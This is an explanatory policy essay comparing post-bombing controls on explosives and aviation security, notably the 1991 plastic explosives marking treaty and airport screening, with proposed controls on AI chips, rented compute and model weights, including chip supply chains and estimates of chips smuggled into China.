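# Explosives and Aviation Security as Precedents for Controlling AI Chips, Cloud Computing and Model Weights

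## What was controlled after the bombings, and what would be controlled in AI?

Input controls are rules that restrict access to something a person needs to commit a harmful act. They differ from laws that punish the act and measures that guard the target. For example, governments that license dynamite or limit who may buy certain fertilizers hope to stop bombers while they are still gathering materials. Since the early 2020s, governments and researchers have applied the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the restricted goods would be specialized chips, computing power rented over a network, and the files that contain finished AI models.

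Acting this early needs a justification, because most people who buy fertilizer or rent computers mean no harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, gives the usual one. Policymakers mostly prefer to fine or tax harmful conduct after it occurs, but some harms are too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. The paper cites existing rules on nuclear materials and on the chemicals used to make chemical weapons. Explosives and aviation security provide further precedents, including some failures.

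### Explosives, their ingredients and airline passengers

Manufactured explosives come out of factories: dynamite, the blasting agents that quarries use, the plastic explosives that armies buy. A government can therefore place duties on the maker. The 1991 plastic explosives treaty, for instance, has factories mix in a detection agent, a substance that lets detectors find the explosive later, according to ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention*. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency.)

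A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that people can also make into an explosive. The best known is ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (National Academies, 2018) lists 28 precursors of concern, and anyone can buy most of them in shops or online. Controls on precursors address only part of the bombing problem. Most explosives incidents reported in the United States involve commercial explosives, fireworks or gunpowder (National Academies, 2018). The 2013 Boston bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260, used pyrotechnic powder.

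Airline passengers fit the term "controlled input" only loosely, because they are not an ingredient of a bomb. Under ICAO's *Annex 17*, the international standards for aviation security, states take measures to keep attackers and their weapons off aircraft. Airport checkpoints work the same way wherever an explosive came from, but they protect only what lies behind them, so a bomber who gives up on the airport can still take the bomb to a railway station. The closest equivalent in AI is a cloud company that establishes who its customers are before renting them chips. This check also screens people, but it controls access to the input itself rather than to a potential target.

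The main attacks and the controls that came after them:

- **1974.** After a run of hijackings, ICAO's council adopted Annex 17 in March, by the account of the standards catalog GlobalSpec.
- **1985.** A bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 over the Atlantic. The aviation training firm Sassofia (2025) credits the attack with showing the need for better baggage screening.
- **1988.** A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December. The plastic explosives treaty opened for signature on 1 March 1991 and entered into force on 21 June 1998, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010).
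- **1993 and 1995.** Truck bombs struck the World Trade Center in New York and the federal building in Oklahoma City. Congress ordered a study of explosives and precursors, which appeared in 1998, then security standards for high-risk chemical facilities (2007) and controls on ammonium nitrate (2008).
- **2011.** A bomb in Oslo killed eight people and injured more than 200. In 2014 a European Union regulation took effect that by default bans sales of listed precursors to the general public.

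The bombings did not necessarily cause the rules that followed them. The link is documented for Lockerbie. The Earl of Caithness, a Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament in March 1991 that the treaty grew out of a British and Czechoslovak initiative launched after the bombing. The American laws of 2007 and 2008 are harder to trace to a single event because they came more than a decade after Oklahoma City.

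### Chips, rented compute and model weights

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data center chips, not consumer hardware.

Compute is the computing power that such chips supply, and a developer can use it without owning a chip. Most AI development takes place on rented hardware, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. Customers send instructions over a network and get results back, which is known as remote access. Because the chip never moves, a rule about shipping chips across a border does not by itself stop a foreign customer from using them. This is why there is interest in customer checks, which require a seller to establish who a buyer is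 and what the purchase is for.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish it, which makes the model open-weight. Publication is irreversible. A hosting website can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

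### Why making a model takes more chips than running one

Training makes a model. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question, without changing the weights.

Training a model takes far more chips than running one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Smaller developers can use fewer. The AI company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Sastry and colleagues guessed that running a single copy of a model takes "only a few dozen chips", and later work supports them. *Typical-query energy figures mislead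 institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) estimates that running four stand-ins for leading models would take at least 8, 8, 16 and 32 Nvidia H200 chips respectively.

Memory sets that minimum. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a machine with eight of them holds 1,128 gigabytes. If each weight takes up one byte, the machine has room for about a trillion weights, less whatever the model needs as working space. Once the weights fit, the machine can answer questions. Training has to get through a vast body of data before the model is out of date, so the work must be divided among many chips. Running 10,000 chips for 60 days, which is near the bottom of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, comes to 14.4 million chip-hours. Thirty-two chips of the same kind would need about 51 years to supply that many, even if they had enough memory for the job.

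The gap in compute is between one training run and one running copy. Across all copies and users, inference takes as much compute as training or more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rough estimate that OpenAI's yearly spending on the two was of the same order of magnitude, and Sastry and colleagues cite a figure from Amazon's cloud division that put inference at 90% of its workload. For controlling misuse, though, the compute needed for a single copy matters most, because a small group with a harmful purpose may need only enough chips for its own use, whereas a company that serves millions of people needs a great many.

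Training frontier models keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The final training run took only a small share of research and development compute at the three developers Epoch AI examined, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI's total research and development compute was about ten times that of the other two. Companies behind the frontier can skip many of the experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works.

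Current rules follow this logic and focus on training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, as models reason for longer before they answer, developers embed them in software that lets them use tools, and compressed versions run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in one that tries many answers and reasons at length. Hardware would still matter because longer reasoning also uses chips, but more of the relevant computing would take place in many small jobs, which are harder to identify than one run that lasts for months.

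### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

*Detectability* comes from size. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest sites now use as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them through satellite images and building permits. But satellite images show little of the work inside, and most large data centers mainly do ordinary computing.

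*Excludability* means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people also cannot use the same capacity at the same time, whereas a published dataset or algorithm costs almost nothing to copy. *Quantifiability* means that an inspector can count chips, and that each chip has a known speed and memory.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia then had over 90% of the market for data center GPU design.

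Their ratings of compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that results, are judgments and not measurements:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

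In the last column, a trained model is rated "high" on concentration because few organizations can build a leading one. The rating counts only the makers, and the number of holders is unlimited once a developer publishes the weights.

### Four tests for a precedent

Sastry and colleagues chose their four properties to distinguish compute from data, algorithms and talent. Comparing chips with explosives requires a slightly different set. Sellers can count sacks of fertilizer or refuse to sell them as easily as they can with processors, so quantifiability and excludability do little to distinguish chips from the earlier cases, though they matter a good deal for weights. The other two properties still apply, and the history of bombings suggests two more.

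*Producer concentration* is the number of companies or states that make the thing, and therefore the number that a rule has to bind. *Detectability* is whether an inspector can find the thing, or notice its use, after it has left the factory. Detection can involve quite different tasks. Airport screeners have to find a small quantity of explosive in a suitcase, while analysts using satellite images only have to find a building full of chips. Finding one chip in a suitcase is the same kind of problem as finding the explosive.

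The *volume of legitimate use* is the amount of honest trade for each misuse. When it is large, a rule burdens many innocent buyers for every attacker it stops, and suspicious purchases are hard to notice. Sastry and colleagues accept this point for AI and recommend that controls exclude small-scale computing.

*Substitution* is a switch to another material, method or target when a rule restricts the first choice. The National Academies call this displacement, and describe attackers moving from one precursor to another, from homemade explosives to other kinds, or from bombs to a different form of attack. They report that in Northern Ireland, where rules targeted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and kept up the level of damage.

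A precedent is informative when the feature that made the old control work or fail is also present in the new case, even if the cases differ in other ways. If marking plastic explosives works because a few factories can add the detection agent for everyone, then it is a useful precedent for AI, because advanced chips also come from a few factories.

There also has to be good evidence that the old control had the effect its supporters claim. The ammonium nitrate program that Congress ordered in 2008 cannot explain why, as of 2018, the United States had seen no large vehicle bombing since Oklahoma City, because the program was still in rulemaking. The National Academies also warn that just after an attack, frightened people tend to neglect how likely another one is and to overrate the benefit of preventive measures. A control adopted at such a time shows what was politically possible, but its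 effectiveness needs separate proof.

Sastry and colleagues make a similar comparison between compute and uranium. Both are physical inputs that are hard to produce, and both go through a long and expensive process before they become dangerous. Compute is easier to control in that its production is more concentrated. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, oversees. But chips are harder to detect at borders because they give off no radiation.

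The comparison is weakest for model weights. A published bomb design has seldom been enough to give anyone a nuclear weapon, because the builder still needs uranium, but published weights let a moderately skilled person skip the training run, which is the step that required large numbers of chips.

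## Does control work better when few producers make the thing?

A government that wants a product changed has fewer companies to deal with when only a few make it. The 1991 Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection relies on this by placing its main duty on the states where factories make plastic explosives. As of June 2024, the treaty had 156 parties, of which 25 had declared themselves producers, according to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024).

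The treaty is an encouraging precedent for AI chips in one respect, because the maker of the most notorious plastic explosive began marking it years before the treaty took effect. But the explosive the maker had already sold remained unmarked, and there is no good evidence that marking ever prevented an attack.

### From Lockerbie to a treaty

The Lockerbie bomb of December 1988 killed all 259 people on board Pan Am Flight 103 and 11 on the ground. British investigators concluded that someone had hidden plastic explosive in a portable radio cassette player. The aviation lawyer Piera Valdés (2025) recounts in a review for ICAO, *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee on the Examination*, that forensic analysis later identified the explosive as Semtex, a commercial product from Czechoslovakia. Less than a year later, a similar bomb destroyed UTA Flight 772 over the Sahara.

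Plastic explosives have legitimate uses in mining, construction and the military. They are stable and can be molded by hand. They also give off very little vapor, which made them hard for dogs and 1980s detectors to find.

ICAO's council called for an international marking scheme six weeks after Lockerbie. In March 1989 a group of specialists concluded that an additive could make plastic explosives detectable. Britain and Czechoslovakia proposed a treaty that autumn, and a conference in Montreal adopted the text by consensus on 1 March 1991. The process took a little over two years, and Piera Valdés calls it the fastest for any ICAO treaty.

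One compromise the delegates made for this speed was a narrow scope. Some delegations wanted to cover other explosives, and the airlines' association IATA asked the conference to allow for adding them later. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, China and Japan were among those opposed. They argued that the specialists had tested only plastic and sheet explosives, and that a narrow treaty would win ratifications sooner. John Augustin, a lawyer whose 1992 study Piera Valdés cites, thought the delegates had put early entry into force ahead of long-term effectiveness.

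### What the Convention requires

The treaty requires each party to prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory, which in practice means passing a law that binds its factories. Factories must spread a detection agent evenly through the explosive so that vapor detectors can pick it up. A technical annex defines the explosives covered and lists the permitted agents, currently three, with a minimum concentration for each.

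Parties must also stop unmarked explosives from entering or leaving their territory. Military and police authorities may still move unmarked stock under the state's control for purposes consistent with the treaty. Small quantities used in research, training and forensic work are also exempt. For three years after joining, producers could keep building unmarked explosive into shells, missiles and other military devices.

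The negotiators wanted producers to join before the treaty took effect. It could not enter into force until 60 days after 35 states had joined, including at least five "producer States", meaning states where the explosives are made. Each state declares for itself whether it is a producer.

The treaty's requirement for five producer states was easier to meet than its requirement for 35 states in total. Dates in the Dutch government's treaty database show that Norway, the Czech Republic, Spain, Slovakia and Switzerland had met the first by April 1995. Reaching 35 states took another three years. By then 11 of the 35 were producers, including the United States, Britain and France. The rule did not require any of those three, because it counted producer states regardless of how much they made.

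Some important states joined late or have not joined. Russia, a producer, ratified only in 2007. Israel and Pakistan signed in 1991 but have not ratified. China applies the treaty to Hong Kong, which it declared a non-producing region, but not to the mainland.

The treaty also created a commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts to keep the annex up to date. An amendment goes through these steps:

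1. The commission recommends a change, by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.
2. ICAO's council may put the proposal to the parties, which have 90 days to comment. The commission considers their comments and reports back.
3. The council may then propose the amendment for adoption. It passes unless five or more parties object in writing within another 90 days.
4. It normally enters into force 180 days later, except for parties that objected.

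Silence therefore counts as consent, so the council doesn't need to collect 156 ratifications for a technical correction. The parties have used the procedure twice, in 2002 to remove one agent from the list and in 2005 to raise the minimum concentration of another from 0.1% to 1%.

The treaty's amendment procedure covers only the annex. Japan proposed a clause for amending the rest of the treaty, requiring at least five producer States to ratify any change, but the United States and Germany opposed it and the conference left it out. Attackers have since turned increasingly to improvised explosives, and extending the treaty to cover them would require new treaty-making. Piera Valdés counts this among the treaty's main weaknesses.

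The commission has meanwhile run out of work. It did not meet between 2010 and 2021. In March 2024 the council concluded that it had fulfilled its original role, and asked ICAO's legal committee to consider whether to redefine or close the commission. The question was on the committee's agenda again in October 2026, according to ICAO's *Provisional Agenda of the 40th Session of the Legal Committee* (2026).

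### One factory and its customers

Semtex shows what control can achieve when a single company makes the product, in this case Explosia, near the Czech town of Pardubice. Time's *Czechoslovakia The Arms Merchants' Dilemma* reported in 1990 that Prague's new government had halted exports until markers were available. By its own account in *Semtex*, Explosia began marking the explosive in 1991, seven years before the treaty entered into force. The company also cut the shelf life of new Semtex from ten years to five, according to Eurozine's *The lives and afterlives of Cold War weapons*.

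Explosia could comply at less expense than most producers could, because Semtex made up a fraction of one percent of the explosives and propellants it produced. The Czechoslovak state also had a reason to act, since people tended to blame it for bombs made with other countries' explosives. A company would have more reason to resist controls on its main product.

None of this helped with the Semtex already abroad. President Václav Havel said in March 1990 that the Communist government had shipped 1,000 tons to Libya, which he estimated could supply the world's terrorists for 150 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Tons of Czech Explosive Sent to Libya, Havel Says* (1990) reports that he also said his government was "unable to make Libya return the Semtex."

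The amount Libya received is uncertain. A commonly repeated figure is about 700 tons between 1975 and 1981. Explosia disputes Havel's number and says it made a total of 690 tons of plastic explosive for export, for all customers. Explosia has an interest in a low figure, and Havel may have had an interest in a high one for the regime he replaced. The Los Angeles Times reported that the plant made about 100 tons a year, so 700 tons would have been its entire output for those seven years. Libya may well have received less than that, although none of these accounts suggests that the amount was small.

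A small leak from such a stock was enough to do great harm. In 1987 French authorities found two tons on a Libyan freighter bound for Ireland, and British officials believed that the Irish Republican Army had received at least two tons more. Together these amounts are less than 1% of 700 tons.

Even when a single state-controlled producer made the explosive, foreign governments struggled to learn where it had gone. Czechoslovakia first told Britain that exports had ended in 1982. It later said that "special deliveries" to East Germany and Hungary had continued until 1989, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament's debates.

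### Deadlines for old stock

The negotiators knew that unmarked explosives were already in circulation. They gave civilian holders three years, and military and police holders fifteen, to destroy them, use them up for permitted purposes, mark them or make them permanently harmless. The fifteen-year deadline doesn't apply to explosive already inside a shell or missile when a state joins, which may stay there indefinitely.

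Each state's deadlines depend on when it joined, and a state that never joins has none. For the first 35 parties, the deadlines fell in June 2001 and June 2013. Russia's military deadline came in November 2022. Libya joined in 2002, so its armed forces had until December 2017, six years after the government that had bought the Semtex lost power.

ICAO cannot inspect factories or stockpiles, or confirm that anyone has destroyed explosives. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose own organization carries out on-site inspections. He also thinks that fifteen years may have been too long. Old Semtex decays, and Explosia reports that it hardens and falls apart in extreme heat. Decay may have removed more of the Libyan stock from use than the treaty did, though nobody has published an inventory that would show whether it did.

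### Did marking stop any bombs?

There appears to be no documented case of an attack that failed because a detector picked up a marking agent. Marking may still have deterred people without leaving evidence, or security services may have kept successes secret. But one might expect a control in force since 1998 to have produced some public evidence, and ICAO has had trouble finding out even whether states comply.

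In September 2021, the International Civil Aviation Organization sent parties to the explosives treaty a survey about implementation and about how well current equipment finds unmarked explosives. The answers were too poor to support conclusions. The expert commission favored an independent study, but the council declined to pay for one. The last comprehensive figures on national laws date from 2000, when only 50 states had passed legislation to carry out the aviation security treaties they had joined. Piera Valdés infers that implementation of the explosives treaty is probably limited too. He also credits the treaty with substantially reducing unmarked stockpiles, but he gives no tonnage, and a reliable figure would be hard to get without inspections.

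Better detection technology has made the question harder to answer. ICAO found that airports now rely only partly on detection agents because other equipment can recognize explosives directly. Explosia says modern devices can detect even the old unmarked Semtex. In 2002, The Christian Science Monitor's *Czechs try to cap plastic explosives sales* still described Semtex as undetectable by dogs and airport devices. If attacks with plastic explosives fell over this period, better scanners would be as plausible a cause as marking.

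Marking also has a built-in limit, which the National Academies pointed out in the 1990s. If a detector finds no marker, the package may still contain an explosive that is old, homemade or of a kind the rule does not cover, so security staff still have to treat a suspicious package as a threat.

### The steps in making an AI chip

A single factory can make finished plastic explosives more or less on its own, so 25 countries can each have their own industry. No country makes the best AI chips alone, since the work passes through several specialized companies.

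| Step | Leading companies | Where most of the work takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | United States, China |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |

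*Design* produces the plan of the circuits. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. Design is the least concentrated of the four steps because a rich company can hire engineers and have another firm manufacture the chips.

*Lithography* machines print those circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. ASML depends on specialist suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss for its mirrors. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China. Older lithography machines are easier to get because the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make them.

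*Fabrication* turns blank silicon into working chips through hundreds of operations. A new factory at TSMC's level costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so even a rival with the right machines could not quickly replace TSMC.

*High-bandwidth memory* is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Without this memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Three companies make nearly all of it.

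A control on chips can therefore target whichever production step has the fewest suppliers. The Dutch government limits what Chinese factories can make by withholding a chipmaking machine rather than regulating the chips themselves. The explosives treaty had no comparable step to target, so it had to bring in producers state by state.

### What China can make

China is the only country trying to do every step of chip production at home. Huawei designs its leading AI chips and SMIC fabricates them, using older lithography machines that make the work slower and more expensive. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions a year, and its best chips were faster. Kessler's figure is an estimate of capacity from a government that has a stake in its controls succeeding.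 It is also well over a year old, and Chinese companies have been expanding.

Memory became a second bottleneck after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next chips would use memory of its own design. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. A prototype is far from a factory full of reliable machines, but both projects target the steps where foreign suppliers have the most control.

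Each restriction that relies on concentrated production also gives the excluded country another reason to pay for its own suppliers, even if they are worse and more expensive. China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls, but the controls made foreign chips a less dependable alternative. When a marker was added to Semtex, Czechoslovakia's customers had less reason than China to start their own factories, because marked Semtex still worked.

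### Who would the producer States be?

The explosives treaty defines a producer State by where manufacture takes place, which would give odd results for chips. The United States would qualify because it has chip factories, including Intel's and TSMC's, but Nvidia's design work would not count. The Netherlands would not qualify, because ASML makes chipmaking machines rather than chips. A sensible chip treaty would have to name the production steps it covered, and would then probably need the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and China to join.

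A treaty open only to recognized states would leave out Taiwan, which is the most important place on the list for fabrication but is not a member of the United Nations or ICAO. The explosives treaty never had to solve this legal problem. A new treaty could admit Taiwan under another status, as the World Trade Organization does by treating it as a "separate customs territory," but China would have to accept the arrangement if it were to join as well.

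The rule of five producers would not transfer easily either. The explosives treaty needed only five of 25 producers, and it could begin without Russia or China because marking explosives was still useful in other countries. With only six states on the list, a rule of five would let the treaty begin even if one of them stayed out. If that state were Taiwan, the treaty would cover very little of the world's advanced production. Naming the states whose ratification was essential would make more sense, although it would give each of them a veto.

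Rivalry is a more serious difference, although the explosives treaty was also negotiated between rivals. Britain and Czechoslovakia made their joint proposal in the autumn of 1989, while the Communists still governed in Prague, and the United States and the Soviet Union then took the same side on its scope. They could agree because marking left their explosives as powerful as before, their armed forces got generous exceptions, and neither side stood to gain if airliners blew up.

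Current American chip controls are meant to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, and China has no reason to sign a treaty that makes this permanent. The parallel with the 1991 treaty on marking plastic explosives therefore largely fails for limits on how many advanced chips a state may have, which are closer to an embargo run by a group of suppliers. The parallel could still hold for a duty that applied equally to every maker and took nothing away from honest users, such as a common standard for identifying chips or checking their location. The United States and China would each have to believe that the other could not use the standard to spy on it or switch off its data centers, a worry that adding a marking chemical to explosives did not raise.

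### The chips already sold

A chip treaty would also have to deal with the many millions of AI chips already sold, which a duty on factories would not cover. The treaty could require owners to register these chips, add a safeguard to them or retire them by a fixed date. Owners would object to retiring them much more than the holders of old explosives did, because a working AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and earns money every day.

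A fifteen-year grace period, like the one armies received for explosives, would be useless here because hardly any chip stays competitive that long. Three years might be reasonable, since new chips soon provide more computing power than the existing stock. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before a treaty would supply at most an eighth of the total after three years.

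Whether that is good enough depends on the misuse. Suppose five million chips are outside the rules and one in a thousand ends up with someone dangerous. Those 5,000 chips would be too few to train a leading model in a useful time, but they could run about 150 copies of a model someone else had trained, even at 32 chips a copy, the highest of the earlier estimates. For running existing models, old chips resemble Libya's Semtex, where the small fraction that leaked was the part that mattered. They are a smaller problem for training new frontier models, and that problem shrinks with each generation of hardware.

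### Chipmakers and model developers

Governments could instead place duties on the companies that train the models. By a generous count, perhaps a dozen companies can produce models at or near the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by several other American and Chinese companies. Regulators could know each of so few companies, and most are subject to either the American or the Chinese government.

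But that is still more companies than make the best lithography machines or the best chips, and the group is easier to join. Arcee trained a large model on 2,048 chips, although this did not put it at the frontier, and no one could enter advanced chipmaking at a comparably small scale.

A single holdout can also undermine controls on model weights more than controls on explosives. A country that refuses to mark its explosives can supply only as much unmarked explosive as its factories make, but a developer that publishes its weights can supply everyone who has the chips to run them. A rule that binds eleven of twelve developers may therefore achieve little if the twelfth's model is nearly as good as the others.

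## Can the thing be found after it has been sold?

A rule that binds manufacturers becomes much less effective once a lawful buyer passes the goods to someone else. The authorities then have to find the item again or notice someone using it. To keep bombs off aircraft, governments do much of their searching at airports, where it does not matter who bought the ingredients. AI has no close equivalent to the airport search. Chips are easy to find when tens of thousands of them are running in one building, but not when they are in crates, and hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China.

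### Why aviation relies on a gate

A bomb that threatens an airliner can be very small. The National Academies chapter *Precursor Chemicals Used to Make Homemade Explosives* (2018) reports that the attempted aircraft bombings of 2001, 2009 and 2010 each involved no more than about a pound of explosive. The Oklahoma City truck bomb held about 5,000 pounds. Someone who wants only a pound of a chemical can buy it as any other customer would, without the conspicuous purchases needed to get thousands of pounds.

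The committee therefore judged it impractical to control very small amounts, so aircraft needed a different defense. It dropped the chemicals that bomb makers use only in detonators or in bombs meant to attack aircraft, and studied bombs carried by vehicles or people.

Unlike a shopping street, an airport has a few checkpoints that every passenger and bag has to go through. A state can put its scanners and trained staff there, where an attacker would also have to bring the bomb.

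Someone can misuse AI without going near the victim, since a model running in one country can help with a cyberattack in another. Any checkpoint would therefore have to be on the supply side, and each option covers only some chips or uses. Customs officers can inspect chips at a border, but AI servers share a customs code with ordinary servers. Cloud companies can check the people who rent chips, but not the people who own them. Large data centers hold many chips in one place, but only training and large-scale services need that many.

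Training and running a model differ in scale, much as a truck bomb and an aircraft bomb do. Training a leading model takes at least roughly 10,000 chips, whereas 32 or fewer can run a copy. Small purchases of chips are still easier to control than small purchases of chemicals, because each AI chip is expensive and can be identified individually. A seller could reasonably keep a record of every chip, which would be impossible for every pound of a household product.

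### How often airport screening fails

Governments test their checkpoints by sending people through with forbidden items. In 2000 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that screeners had missed 13% of dangerous objects in tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987. It later found that screeners did considerably worse as the tests became more realistic.

More recent official failure rates are secret, but some have leaked. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. The department did not confirm the number, but it reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the same day. In 2017 a source told ABC that 80% was "in the ballpark" for the failure rate in a later round.

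Real attackers would probably get through less often than these rates of 80% and 96%, because most of them know less about how checkpoints work than government testers do and have more to lose. The published numbers come from different kinds of test, so we can't conclude from them that screening got worse between 1987 and 2015. But with rates this high, it is hard to argue that checkpoints work mainly by catching nearly everything. Much of their value probably lies in deterring attackers and forcing them to use smaller or less reliable devices.

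A check that misses most of what it looks for could be more useful against chip smuggling than against bombs. If it finds only 5% of the things it should, a single bomb has a 95% chance of getting through, and one is enough to do the damage. A smuggler who moves 100 servers past the same check has only about a 0.6% chance of losing none of them, if the chances are independent (0.95^100). They often aren't, because servers in one shipment share the same paperwork. Still, smuggled chips have to keep working for months or years to be worth the money, which gives investigators time that airport screeners don't have.

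### What makes a large data center visible

Power use is the most obvious sign of a large chip site. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100 chips draw 25 megawatts before cooling, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. That is about what an average American home uses around the clock. A large site therefore needs either its own generators or a grid connection big enough for a town, which the utility has to know about in advance.

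Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The fans and chillers usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them, and Epoch AI counts them to estimate how much power a site can use. Construction also leaves evidence in building permits, cleared land and new substations. Purchases of chips and of electrical equipment such as transformers leave records too.

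The signs weaken as the site gets smaller:

| H100 chips | Power before cooling | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40 kilowatts | Little apart from the purchase |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | Electricity use like that of many commercial buildings |
| 20,000 | 25 megawatts | A large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment |
| 320,000 | 400 megawatts | Major construction, visible from space for months |

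The last row is about the size of the 401-megawatt site that TeraWulf plans to build for Anthropic in Kentucky. Newer chips each draw more power, so fewer would fit within the same limits.

There is no agreed size below which a data center can be hidden. A reasonable guess from these numbers is that the outward signs become unreliable somewhere between 1 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 800 to 8,000 H100s, because hospitals and factories use similar amounts of power. A government with access to its own utilities' records could find smaller sites than a foreign analyst with satellite images. The 2,048 chips on which Arcee trained its large model would need perhaps 4 megawatts, so a capable model, if not a leading one, could be trained in a fairly inconspicuous building.

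Finding the building also doesn't show whether the chips inside are there lawfully. China has many large data centers, and they look the same in satellite images whether Huawei or a smuggler supplied the chips. To tell the difference, investigators have to compare records of what companies bought with what they could plausibly use.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An official with the sales records and a rough estimate of the country's data center capacity could have noticed the mismatch without visiting any site.

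### How many restricted chips reached China?

The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, and since December 2025 has allowed some licensed sales of one model, the H200. Estimates of how many restricted chips China gained access to anyway vary greatly, partly because some count only smuggled chips while others also include chips outside China that Chinese companies rent. Such renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

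Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published an early estimate in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range was wide because they had little public evidence.

Epoch AI has instead added up reported cases, which total about 157,000 chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s. The method misses any scheme that never became public. It may also count some chips twice, once when someone diverted them and again when a dealer in China offered them for sale.

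A single company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and, by Grunewald's account, found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing 50,000 may have been in storage, but Nvidia could not find them at first even with Megaspeed's cooperation, which shows how poor the records were.

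The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips that use more power.

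The 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where each AI chip was made and where it went. Outsiders cannot check the model, and SemiAnalysis gives no range for the figure, but some of the supporting evidence is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares China's trade statistics with those of Taiwan, which makes many AI servers. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

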